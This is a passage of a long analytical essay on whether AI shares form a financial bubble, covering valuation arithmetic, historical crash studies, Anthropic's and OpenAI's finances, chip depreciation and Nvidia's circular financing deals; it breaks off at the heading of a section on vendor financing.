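In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) describes a bubble as a kind of social epidemic. News of rising prices excites investors, who pass on stories that seem to justify the rise. The stories bring in more buyers, including some who doubt that the investment is worth the price but envy other people's gains or enjoy the gamble. Their buying pushes prices up again. In this account, investors don't have to be crazy, because the stories are plausible, and the bubble doesn't have to end in a permanent collapse. American shares recovered after the crashes that began in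 1929, 2000 and 2007.

Shiller's main evidence is that share prices have swung far more than the dividends companies later paid. His original comparison assumed that investors always demand the same rate of return. Critics reply that investors may reasonably demand a higher return in a recession, which would lower prices without any epidemic, and the argument has never been settled.

The historian Charles Kindleberger, drawing on the economist Hyman Minsky, described how a boom usually develops:

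1. A new opportunity, such as an invention, raises the profits that people expect.
2. Investment and prices rise, and lenders supply more credit.
3. People start buying mainly because prices are rising, including many who know little about the business.
4. Profits disappoint or lenders become cautious, and some insiders sell.
5. Owners rush to sell while they still can, and borrowers who have to sell push prices down further.

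Minsky thought that long booms weaken the financial system. Early in a boom, borrowers can repay their loans out of income. Those who borrow later can cover only the interest, and the last to borrow can't cover even that unless the assets they bought keep rising in price.

ChatGPT fits the first step well, and the investors who bought Allbirds shares on the news of its move into AI fit the third. But like Gartner's hype cycle, the sequence is much easier to apply afterwards, because at the time a pause in a long boom looks the same as the start of a panic.

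Laboratory markets avoid this problem. Ivey Business School cites experiments by Vernon Smith, another Nobel laureate, as a warning about AI shares. In Smith's best-known design, volunteers traded an asset whose average payout they all knew, so they could calculate its value. Prices still rose well above that value and then crashed, although the bubbles shrank as the same people gained experience. The value of AI companies is in dispute, but these experiments show that bubbles can occur even when traders can calculate what an asset is worth.

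### How much of a price is belief

A share is worth the payouts its owner will receive, each reduced to allow for the wait and the risk. If payouts grow at a steady rate forever, the sum simplifies to:

price = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand, and the formula works only if it is higher than the growth rate. Take a company that will pay out $10 billion next year, and investors who demand 9 percent:

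| Expected yearly growth | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| 4% | $200 billion |
| 5% | $250 billion |
| 6% | $333 billion |
| 7% | $500 billion |
| 8% | $1,000 billion |

At a 9 percent discount rate, the company loses 40 percent of its value if investors cut their growth forecast from 6 to 4 percent, even though next year's payout is the same. If they keep the 6 percent forecast but raise the discount rate to 10 percent, its value falls by 25 percent.

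Timing matters nearly as much. If all the payouts arrive five years later than investors expected, the company is worth 35 percent less today. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will transform the economy over decades, and shareholders who paid for a faster change would still lose money.

Real valuations are more complicated, since AI labs pay out nothing now and no company can outgrow the economy forever. Analysts usually forecast the early years one by one and use the formula for the later years. For a young lab, nearly all the value comes from those later years, where the forecasts are least reliable.

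The formula supports Fama on one point. A sensible change of mind can cause a large fall in price, so a crash alone doesn't prove there was a bubble. The formula also gives skeptics a better method, since they can start from the price and work out what investors must believe. Anyone who pays $500 billion for the company in the table must believe it will grow 7 percent a year forever. If the economy grows at 4 or 5 percent a year, the company would eventually have to be bigger than the economy.

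The economist Gary Smith thinks most AI shares fail this kind of test. In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he compares them to dot-com shares, whose prices no plausible assumption about income could justify. He thinks people buying AI shares are hoping to sell them soon to "an even bigger fool".

### Can anyone spot a bubble in time?

Greenwood and colleagues took up Fama's challenge. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40 percent within the next two years.

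Fama was right on average. Over the next two years these industries returned about as much as the rest of the market, because many of them kept rising. Health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained over 65 percent a year for three years.

Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed. The crash rate was 53 percent, compared with 14 percent for a randomly chosen two-year period, as Advisor Perspectives (2017) notes. The risk of a crash was 20 percent after a gain of 50 percent over the market, and 80 percent after a gain of 150 percent.

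Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile or risen abruptly, when companies were issuing a lot of new shares, and when young firms had done better than old ones. Forty cases is a small sample, though, and several overlap. Four come from the dot-com boom alone. The team found similar patterns abroad, which makes the result more convincing.

Acting on a correct warning can still be expensive. Share prices in the industries that crashed typically rose another 30 percent over six months before they peaked. In December 1996, Shiller warned about high American share prices, which then doubled before they fell.

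Anthropic's record share sale is the kind of issuance that worried Greenwood and colleagues. A column in Times Ascent put AI-related shares close to the 100 percent threshold, and if that was right, past cases suggest roughly even odds of a crash. Some of the fall may already have happened. According to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), Nvidia was about 48 percent below its peak in late November. A fall of that size across the whole industry would count as a crash.

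### Price, concentration and spending

The most common measure of whether shares are expensive is the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly earnings per share. In late 2025 the S&P 500 index of large American companies stood at 23 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with 14 for Britain's main index. Shiller's version divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, so that one good year doesn't make shares look cheap. This ratio passed 40 for the first time since the dot-com crash. Bank of America found in September 2025 that the S&P 500 was "statistically expensive" on 19 of 20 measures, Fortune reported.

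High price-to-earnings ratios predict poor returns over a decade better than they predict when a crash will come. They can also be justified if earnings are about to grow quickly, which is what people disagree about.

Investors have also put an unusual share of their money into a few companies. In late 2025 the five largest made up 30 percent of the S&P 500, the highest concentration in half a century. Technology companies made up about 40 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Financial institutions sound a warning over AI bubble*. As a result, an ordinary saver with an index fund has a large bet on AI and will share in the losses if those companies are overpriced, though concentration alone doesn't mean they are.

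For spending, historians of technology have obvious comparisons. *The Wall Street Journal* published these estimates in September 2026:

| American investment boom | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| AI | 3.6% |
| Railroads, 19th century | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways, 1950s | 1.1% |
| Internet, 1996–2003 | 1.1% |

AI is clearly a very large bet, but the table doesn't show whether it is a bad one. Taxpayers paid for the highways, so no shareholders could lose money on them. Railways and the internet were both enormously useful, but they ruined many of their investors. Railway companies built competing lines between the same towns, and telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed in 2001.

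The analyst Julien Garran's widely repeated claim that the AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com one is a much worse comparison than these, because his total isn't limited to AI. Morningstar's *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy* explains that it also includes housing, offices, venture capital and NFTs (digital collectibles). The total measures money that he thinks low interest rates have misdirected across the whole economy.

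### "The profits are real"

The usual reply is that the companies behind the AI boom are among the most profitable in history, unlike the unprofitable companies behind the dot-com boom. Strategists at Goldman Sachs argued in October 2025 that technology shares had risen mainly because earnings had, and that the leading companies had unusually strong finances. According to figures from Morgan Stanley's wealth-management arm, cited by rocanews in *Will the Bubble Ever Burst?*, companies in the AI data center business had produced 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns and 80 percent of its profit growth since ChatGPT's release. That doesn't look like a mania, in which prices would rise faster than profits.

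Both banks earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds, so they have an incentive to keep clients buying. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has a stronger incentive. In July 2026 he denied that the chip boom would end soon and said that "this time is different", a phrase that Fortune called infamous and that investors usually quote as a joke about bubbles. These interests are a reason to check the argument, but part of it is right. Nvidia's earnings are real, and dot-com companies such as Pets.com had no comparable earnings.

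However, profits offer limited protection against a crash. In Greenwood and colleagues' American data, fast sales growth did not help distinguish industries whose shares crashed from those whose shares kept rising. Cisco, which sold much of the internet's networking equipment, was profitable in early 2000, and its shares still fell by more than 80 percent.

AI profits also depend on the spending that people are worried about. If a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years, the chipmaker records $60 billion of revenue immediately, but the hyperscaler subtracts only $10 billion a year from its profits. Their combined profits therefore look highest during the buildout. If the hyperscaler stops buying, the chipmaker's earnings drop immediately, and shares that looked cheap relative to those earnings turn out to have been expensive. Goldman's point about strong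 finances is also weaker now, because the hyperscalers have borrowed heavily in 2026.

The question may also have no single answer for the whole industry. Stringham compares it to asking whether the internet was overvalued in 1996, when some parts were wildly overpriced and others underpriced. A chipmaker with huge current earnings and a start-up with only a plan need separate valuations, even if their shares rise and fall together.

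### The "97 percent" study

In November 2026 many news outlets reported a 97 percent chance that AI shares were in a bubble. The number comes from economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge, who used financial journalism as evidence.

The economists had language models read about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. The articles were published between 1843 and 2013, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). Nearly half a million discussed financial markets in some depth (published counts differ between 468,000 and 486,000). The models scored each of these for signs of a bubble, such as talk of speculation or excessive prices. They then combined the scores into an index and compared it with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s.

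Journalists overestimated the risk of a crash. Their articles implied on average a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, while the true frequency was 5.7 percent, 中财网 reports. The economists therefore looked for times when the press was gloomier than its own average. In *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, Wilkins (2026) quotes one of them, Marco Grotteria, as saying that the press "cries wolf all the time" but is sometimes right.

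The index gave a 94 percent probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash and 97 percent in September 2026. Two other statistical models put the 2026 probability at about 40 percent, which is still far above the historical average. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the choice of model, it is much less certain than the 97 percent figure suggests.

The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, points out that none of the three figures is the chance of an imminent crash. The business school blurred this point in its own announcement, Grotteria and Othen (2026), which is titled *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*.

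The index caught 74 percent of bubble periods, but its usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one month in ten belongs to a bubble, and that the index flags 74 percent of those months and 20 percent of the others. Only 29 percent of its warnings would then be correct. Fama would add that historians drew up the list of 22 bubbles knowing which booms had collapsed.

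The Evidence-Based Investor describes other research, by Greenwood and a colleague, Stolborg, in which press coverage grew as prices rose but hardly ever warned investors, so *The Economist* may just be gloomier than most. The London and Cambridge index is a reasonable sign that informed worry is unusually high. It also has modest forecasting value, since it cut errors in predicting the Nasdaq index's return over the next year by 11 percent. The finance scholar Owen Lamont, who used to doubt that there was an AI bubble, now puts the chance of one in American shares at 70 percent.

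### What fund managers think

Professional investors grew more worried at about the same time. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers with $461 billion under management from November 6 to 12, according to 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). Thirty-four percent named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging event), up from 23 percent in October (Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026)). Bank of America asked only which danger worried them most, so the result doesn't mean that a third of them think a crash is likely.

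In October, fund managers with more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those with fewer by 37 percentage points. In November the gap fell to 12 points, and *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that this was the largest monthly drop since June 2006. Fifty-two percent of managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and 16 percent wanted companies to invest more.

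Yet managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those who held fewer. The managers kept just 3.6 percent of their assets in cash, and only 3 percent of them predicted a recession. They seem to have been worried about AI shares, but either didn't expect a general collapse or didn't want to miss further gains if they were wrong.

Widespread worry about a bubble doesn't rule one out, though some people argue that it does because a mania needs believers. A bubble can last as long as enough investors think they will get out before the others. The Evidence-Based Investor cites a 2004 study by Brunnermeier and Nagel, which found that hedge funds bought dot-com shares heavily instead of betting against them. The funds seem to have known that prices were too high, and they avoided much of the fall by selling in time.

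### Bubbles that leave something useful behind

Some economists think society can gain from a bubble even when investors don't. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez argued that every major technology since the Industrial Revolution has spread in two phases. In the first, speculators pay for far more infrastructure than the market can support, and a crash follows. In the second, businesses and governments use the cheap infrastructure, and the benefits spread widely. Perez has treated AI as part of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s, so her theory doesn't necessarily predict a separate crash for AI.

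William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, argues that bubbles may be necessary because nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology, so cautious investors stay away and speculators have to pay for the trial and error. He judges a bubble by whether the money goes into something productive and whether the speculation stays in the stock market or spreads to banks and other lenders. The dot-com crash mostly hurt shareholders, while the housing crash of 2008 brought down banks.

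Bezos made a similar distinction in October 2025 when he called AI an "industrial bubble", as The Daily Upside reported. He compared it to the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, in which many companies failed but some of their drugs saved lives. This view suits Bezos, who founded a company that rents out data centers, but it has some support. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, of which 37 led to bubbles, most of them not calamitous. But a list of important innovations leaves out the failures, so it can't show that a bubble is a sign of a valuable technology.

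In his 2023 essay *What Kind of Bubble Is AI?*, Cory Doctorow distinguishes bubbles by what they leave behind. He puts cryptocurrency among those that leave almost nothing. The dot-com boom left cheap servers, a generation of people who had taught themselves to make websites, and fiber-optic cable that still carries internet traffic. Doctorow expects the AI bubble to leave cheap chips, programmers who are good at applied statistics, and free models that run on ordinary computers.

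Chips would be less useful after a crash than fiber-optic cable, because they go out of date within years while fiber can last for decades. The buildings and power connections will last longer than the chips. Doctorow's list also looks too short after the events of 2026. Mathematical proofs would remain valid even if AI companies went bankrupt, and anyone who has downloaded an open Chinese model could keep using it. But the best models belong to companies, and somebody would have to pay for the electricity and staff to keep them running.

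Even a bubble that leaves a lot behind may have been a bad use of money. Judging that means estimating what the same workers, electricity and savings would otherwise have produced, which is hard for railways and harder for AI. The people who lose money are also often not the ones who benefit. If a retired couple's index fund collapses, cheap computing for later start-ups will do little to help them.

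## Can AI revenue repay what is being spent?

What AI investors get back depends mostly on how much customers end up paying. In September 2023 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated how much that would have to be. The calculation in Cahn's *AI's $200B Question* has three steps:

1. Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion of AI chips a year.
2. Each dollar spent on chips requires roughly another dollar for energy and the rest of the data center, which brings the cost to $100 billion.
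3. The businesses that use the chips need a profit too. If they keep half of what they charge, their customers have to pay $200 billion.

Cahn included no profit for the cloud companies that own the data centers, and he made generous guesses about what large technology companies would earn from AI. His revenue estimate still fell $125 billion short.

Cahn has repeated the calculation as chip sales have grown. The revenue needed rose to $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion a year later. In July 2026 it reached $1.5 trillion (Cahn 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question*). Doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026 also gives about $1.5 trillion.

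The $1.5 trillion is what the equipment bought in one year has to bring in over its whole life, not annually. Cahn estimates that all the equipment bought since ChatGPT's release has to bring in about $3 trillion. If that revenue came in evenly over five years, customers would need to pay about $600 billion a year.

The method can err in either direction. It misses data centers that use Google's own chips, and Cahn expects rising memory prices to make it more of an underestimate. But hyperscalers don't spend all their money on AI, and a company such as Meta can earn a return by selling more advertising, even if it labels none of its revenue as AI.

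In 2024 Cahn expected AI to create enormous value and any losses to fall mainly on investors, since start-ups gain when computing gets cheaper. He also says everyone should stand in awe of Anthropic's growth. His firm, Sequoia, was one of the lead investors when Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, he also suggests why companies might overbuild. He imagines the only AI company in the world, certain that AI will matter as much as the internet. It would collect some revenue and improve its designs before building more. Real companies have rivals, so each may have a good reason to build early even if together they build too much.

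### Ed Zitron's case

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, is much more pessimistic. He doubts that the revenue will ever arrive, for four main reasons:

- **Running costs.** In October 2025 Zitron published figures for Anthropic's bills from Amazon's cloud division. They came to $2.66 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than the $2.55 billion he estimated Anthropic had earned.
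- **Heavy users.** A subscriber pays a fixed fee, but the cost of serving them rises with use. In *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out* (2025), Zitron described programmers who used many times the value of their subscriptions. Sam Altman had already admitted that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan.
- **Thin demand.** In *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (2025), Zitron calculated that five large technology companies would have spent over $560 billion in two years to earn about $35 billion from AI.
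- **Misleading figures.** Companies like to quote annualized revenue and disclose much less about their costs.

Zitron's point about running costs was right for Anthropic in 2025. The company's stock-market filing, which Sacra summarizes, gives revenue of $2.545 billion for those nine months, almost exactly his estimate. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on computing, more than he had found, because Amazon was not its only supplier. It therefore spent $1.72 on computing for every dollar of revenue.

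OpenAI's accounts for 2025 also support him. Zitron himself made them public, and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting, as Cape Fear Advisors explain in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, and the net loss, which includes all other items, was $60.4 billion.

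OpenAI has grown since then. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to A Letter a Day (2026), and the $50 billion annualized figure reported for November would mean about $4.2 billion a month. But the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so it is still far from covering its costs.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's results changed completely within a year. These are the figures for its two latest quarters:

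| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending on computing | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. That spending includes computing for research as well as for customers, so the ratio measures how well revenue supports the whole operation.

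The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic ran short of capacity. Shao (2026) explains in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* that the company usually orders computing 12 to 18 months ahead and has to buy more at short notice if demand or research outgrows the order. About $5 billion of the quarter's computing came from these short-notice purchases, which cost significantly more than long-term contracts. Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply, and TechCrunch thought the dip was probably temporary, as Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

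The quarter's operating loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin in the table excludes both donations and share-based pay, which is a real cost to investors because it reduces their stake in the company.

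#### The $104 billion loss

Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, one of the largest in business history. About $94 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares the loan converts into rise in value to $3 billion, Anthropic must record a $2 billion loss because the note it owes is worth more, even though it has paid out no money.

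Most of the reported loss therefore reflects investors' growing enthusiasm for Anthropic. Over the same nine months, its operating loss was $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

#### How far the filing answers Zitron

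Anthropic's finances are evidence against the claim that models cost too much to run. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Shao that Anthropic's gross margin was about 85 percent, which means serving customers cost around 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That margin excludes the much larger costs of research and training, but in the second quarter Anthropic's revenue covered those costs too.

Heavy users are also less of a problem than they look, because the list price of usage is far above the cost of serving it. If serving costs 15 percent of the list price, a customer on a $200-a-month plan could use about $1,300 worth each month before Anthropic lost money. A customer who used $10,000 worth would still lose the company $1,300 a month, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use.

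Demand for Anthropic's models is also substantial. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. But revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic, First Read* that this was the first quarter to add fewer dollars than the one before.

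Zitron's warning about misleading figures holds up better. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and lists the marketplace's share as a marketing cost. If a customer paid $100 and Amazon kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue, while a company that counted only its own share would report $80. Both methods are legal and give the same profit, but Anthropic's makes its sales and gross margin look larger.

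Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. It will lose some of that revenue if it enforces those rules.

#### Bills still to come

Anthropic's larger risk is the roughly $895 billion it has promised to spend, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. It expects half of that to fall due before 2031. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of the total depends on conditions or can be cancelled before the arrangements take effect. Customers had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases.

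The computing payments due in the 12 months to September 2027 come to $69.8 billion. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of computing, Anthropic would need revenue of about $120 billion over the year, nearly 50 percent above its October pace. This is plausible for a company that grew 47 percent in its last reported quarter, but a year of flat sales would be very expensive.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares have paid for much more growth than that. In mid-November, the company's *S-1/A-3* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. It sold them at $83 on November 19, and by the end of the day investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was about 50 times the past year's revenue.

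Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies new listings, told Shao that only 14 of the 4,110 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 had passed $40 per dollar of sales, and that their shares did worse on average than the market. He thought a valuation above $1.4 trillion needed a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit. But few companies that went public in those years were growing nearly as fast as Anthropic. At its October pace of sales, the price was about $22 per dollar of sales.

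### Does a model earn back what it cost to develop?

Anthropic can make money on its current models without recovering what it spent to develop them. Dario Amodei argued in an August 2025 interview that each model can be a good investment even while the company loses money. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the following year, but by then the company is spending $1 billion on the next model.

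Epoch AI tested that idea on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). It treated the model as a separate business, from its release in August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it about four months later. It estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time and spent about half of it on serving its models. Staff, marketing and administration cost slightly more than the other half.

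OpenAI had also spent roughly $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. The about $3 billion left after serving costs would not have covered this, even if OpenAI had had no other expenses. At that rate, covering it would have taken about seven months, but GPT-5 was on the market for four.

Epoch AI estimated these numbers from incomplete reports, and they cover everything OpenAI sold in the period. Counting all the research as a cost of GPT-5 is also harsh, because later models benefited from that research. But the analysis does identify a weakness in the business. When rivals catch up, a lab has to replace its best model quickly, which leaves the old model less time to pay for itself. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI told Shao that paying extra to reach a new ability first can still be rational, because much of a lab's growth comes from breakthroughs such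 as ChatGPT and Claude Code.

### How long does a chip last?

Data center owners spread the cost of their chips over the years they expect to use them, an accounting practice called depreciation. The longer they expect the chips to last, the higher their profits look in the early years.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of depreciating their servers over too many years. Most assumed that servers would last five or six years. Burry argued that two or three was realistic because Nvidia releases better chips so often, and he estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

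Cahn had similarly argued in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* that chips, unlike railway track, lose value as much better versions come out. Nvidia's next chip, the B100, was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance for a 25 percent higher price, or twice as much computing per dollar.

Nvidia replied to Burry in a memo to analysts, saying that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still in use nearly all the time and earning customers good margins. The head of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said its A100s were fully booked. Both companies profit from the belief that chips last, but their evidence counts against a useful life of two or three years.

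The continued use of old chips doesn't show that they repay their cost, though. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run. If newer chips push the price of the same work down to $1, the owner will keep the old chip running because it still earns 50 cents an hour. But that is only a third of the $1.50 it earned before, and may never repay the purchase price.

The hyperscalers disagree about how long chips last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. A shortage of computing power has strengthened the optimists' case in 2026. If Anthropic has to pay a premium for computing at short notice, owners of older chips should have little trouble renting them out.

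### A worked example

Suppose hyperscalers spend $700 billion in a year, 60 percent of it on chips and 40 percent on buildings that last 20 years. The buildings cost $280 billion, or $14 billion a year. The chips cost $420 billion, which is $84 billion a year if they last five years and $140 billion if they last three.

If the companies assume the chips will last five years and they last three, they will overstate their profits by $56 billion a year, then have to write off the remaining $168 billion at once at the end of the third year. The cash spent is the same either way, but shareholders find out later that the chips were worth less.

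Covering depreciation is not enough, because investors also want a return. The yearly amount that repays a cost K over n years with a return of r works like a mortgage payment:

yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table assumes a return of 10 percent. It also assumes that half of what customers pay goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, so the revenue has to be twice the yearly payment.

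| Billions of dollars a year | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 98 | 154 |
| Payment that also gives a 10% return | 144 | 202 |
| Revenue needed from customers | 287 | 404 |

The shorter chip life raises the revenue needed by about 40 percent. These totals cover only one year's spending and assume that the data centers open and have customers immediately.

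### When each side would be right

If the hyperscalers kept spending $700 billion a year and chips lasted five years, by the fifth year they would have five years' worth of equipment to pay for. Customers would then have to spend about $1.4 trillion a year, close to Cahn's $1.5 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $130 billion in the autumn of 2026. To reach $1.4 trillion on their own, they would have to grow by about 60 percent a year for five years. Both grew much faster than that in 2026, although OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed in October and November. Sales by Google and other companies would reduce the growth they need, as would a cut in the hyperscalers' spending.

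Growth in use may not be enough if prices fall. In the example, half of every dollar remains after running costs. If competition cuts prices by 25 percent and costs stay the same, what remains falls from 50 cents to 25, so customers would have to use twice as much to make up for it. Cahn thinks data center owners have little power to resist such cuts, because computing by the hour is much the same whoever sells it. Better software and chips would offset some of the loss by reducing the cost of each answer. Anthropic lost $600 million of revenue to lower prices in one quarter, but growth in its customers' usage added far more than that.

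Free, open models also threaten the labs. Sacra describes how the coding company Cursor built its own model on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot instead of relying entirely on Claude. If open models become good enough for most work, OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to charge enough to pay for their research, and Zitron will be largely right about them. That would not necessarily ruin data center owners, since open models need chips too, and American companies already rent out computing for Moonshot's latest model.

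How long a chip stays useful depends partly on demand. While computing is scarce, customers still use old chips and prices stay up, so the hyperscalers' assumption that chips last five or six years looks reasonable. If demand slowed just as a lot of new capacity opened, revenue would fall short of expectations, prices would drop and the oldest chips would stop earning money, all at once. Burry's accounting complaint would then matter a great deal, and Anthropic would still owe most of its $895 billion.

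## Who finances the boom, and what would a crash do?

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centers out of profits. The AI labs had no such profits, so they raised money from investors and suppliers. In 2026 the large technology companies began to borrow heavily too. If AI revenue falls short, the damage will depend on who supplied this money and on what terms.

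### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. The best-known case began on September 22, 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in the company. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares and OpenAI spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make.

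| Step | Nvidia's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the shares | $10bn less cash, $10bn more in shares | $10bn more cash, no revenue |
| OpenAI buys the chips | $10bn of revenue, $7.5bn of gross profit | $10bn less cash, $10bn more in equipment |
| The chips age over five years | No effect | A cost of $2bn a year |
| New investors pay 20% more for OpenAI's shares | A $2bn gain | No effect |

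Nvidia gets its $10 billion back and owns part of OpenAI, in return for chips that cost it $2.5 billion. The accounting is legal, but the real profit depends on what the shares are worth. In practice, a cloud company often buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, so the money passes through more companies.

The gain in the last row can be large. Nvidia values its stakes in private companies at cost and adjusts them when it can observe a new price, according to its August 2026 filing. "Other income", which includes interest and gains on public and private shares, made up about 17 percent of its pre-tax profit in the first half of its fiscal year.

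Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI never happened. In December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). In January talks broke down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Jensen Huang then told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026).

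Nvidia invested $30 billion in a funding round that OpenAI completed in the spring. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) shows that some of the round's total was conditional, because $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Nvidia's investment was linked to its products. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion in New Funding to Fuel Global AI Scaling* reports that, as part of the deal, OpenAI secured three gigawatts of computing for running models and two for training.

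#### The Ohio guarantee

In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee some of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a planned data center campus in Ohio. Reports in July had put the guarantee at up to $250 billion, but Nvidia capped it at $105 billion. The developer, SB Energy, belongs to the SoftBank group, one of OpenAI's largest investors. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively.

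According to Nvidia's filing, the guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the buildings open, the first in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and its exposure shrinks over each 20-year lease. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

By November, Nvidia's guarantees for all its partners totaled $118 billion (International Business Times, *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion*, 2026). It had paid nothing on them by October 25 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026). But OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling too. The price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years roughly doubled after the July reports, from 0.40 to 0.82 percent a year, according to an investment manager quoted in Gerut's *Nvidia gave its first-ever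 year-ahead forecast* (2026).

#### OpenAI's deals with AMD and Oracle

AMD, Nvidia's main rival, attracted OpenAI's business in October 2025 by offering it shares. OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips for six gigawatts of computing. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each as OpenAI met certain targets. If the deal raises AMD's share price, OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips.

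Oracle has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. Oracle buys the chips and must raise the money for them before OpenAI pays to use them.

### Vendor financing, then and now

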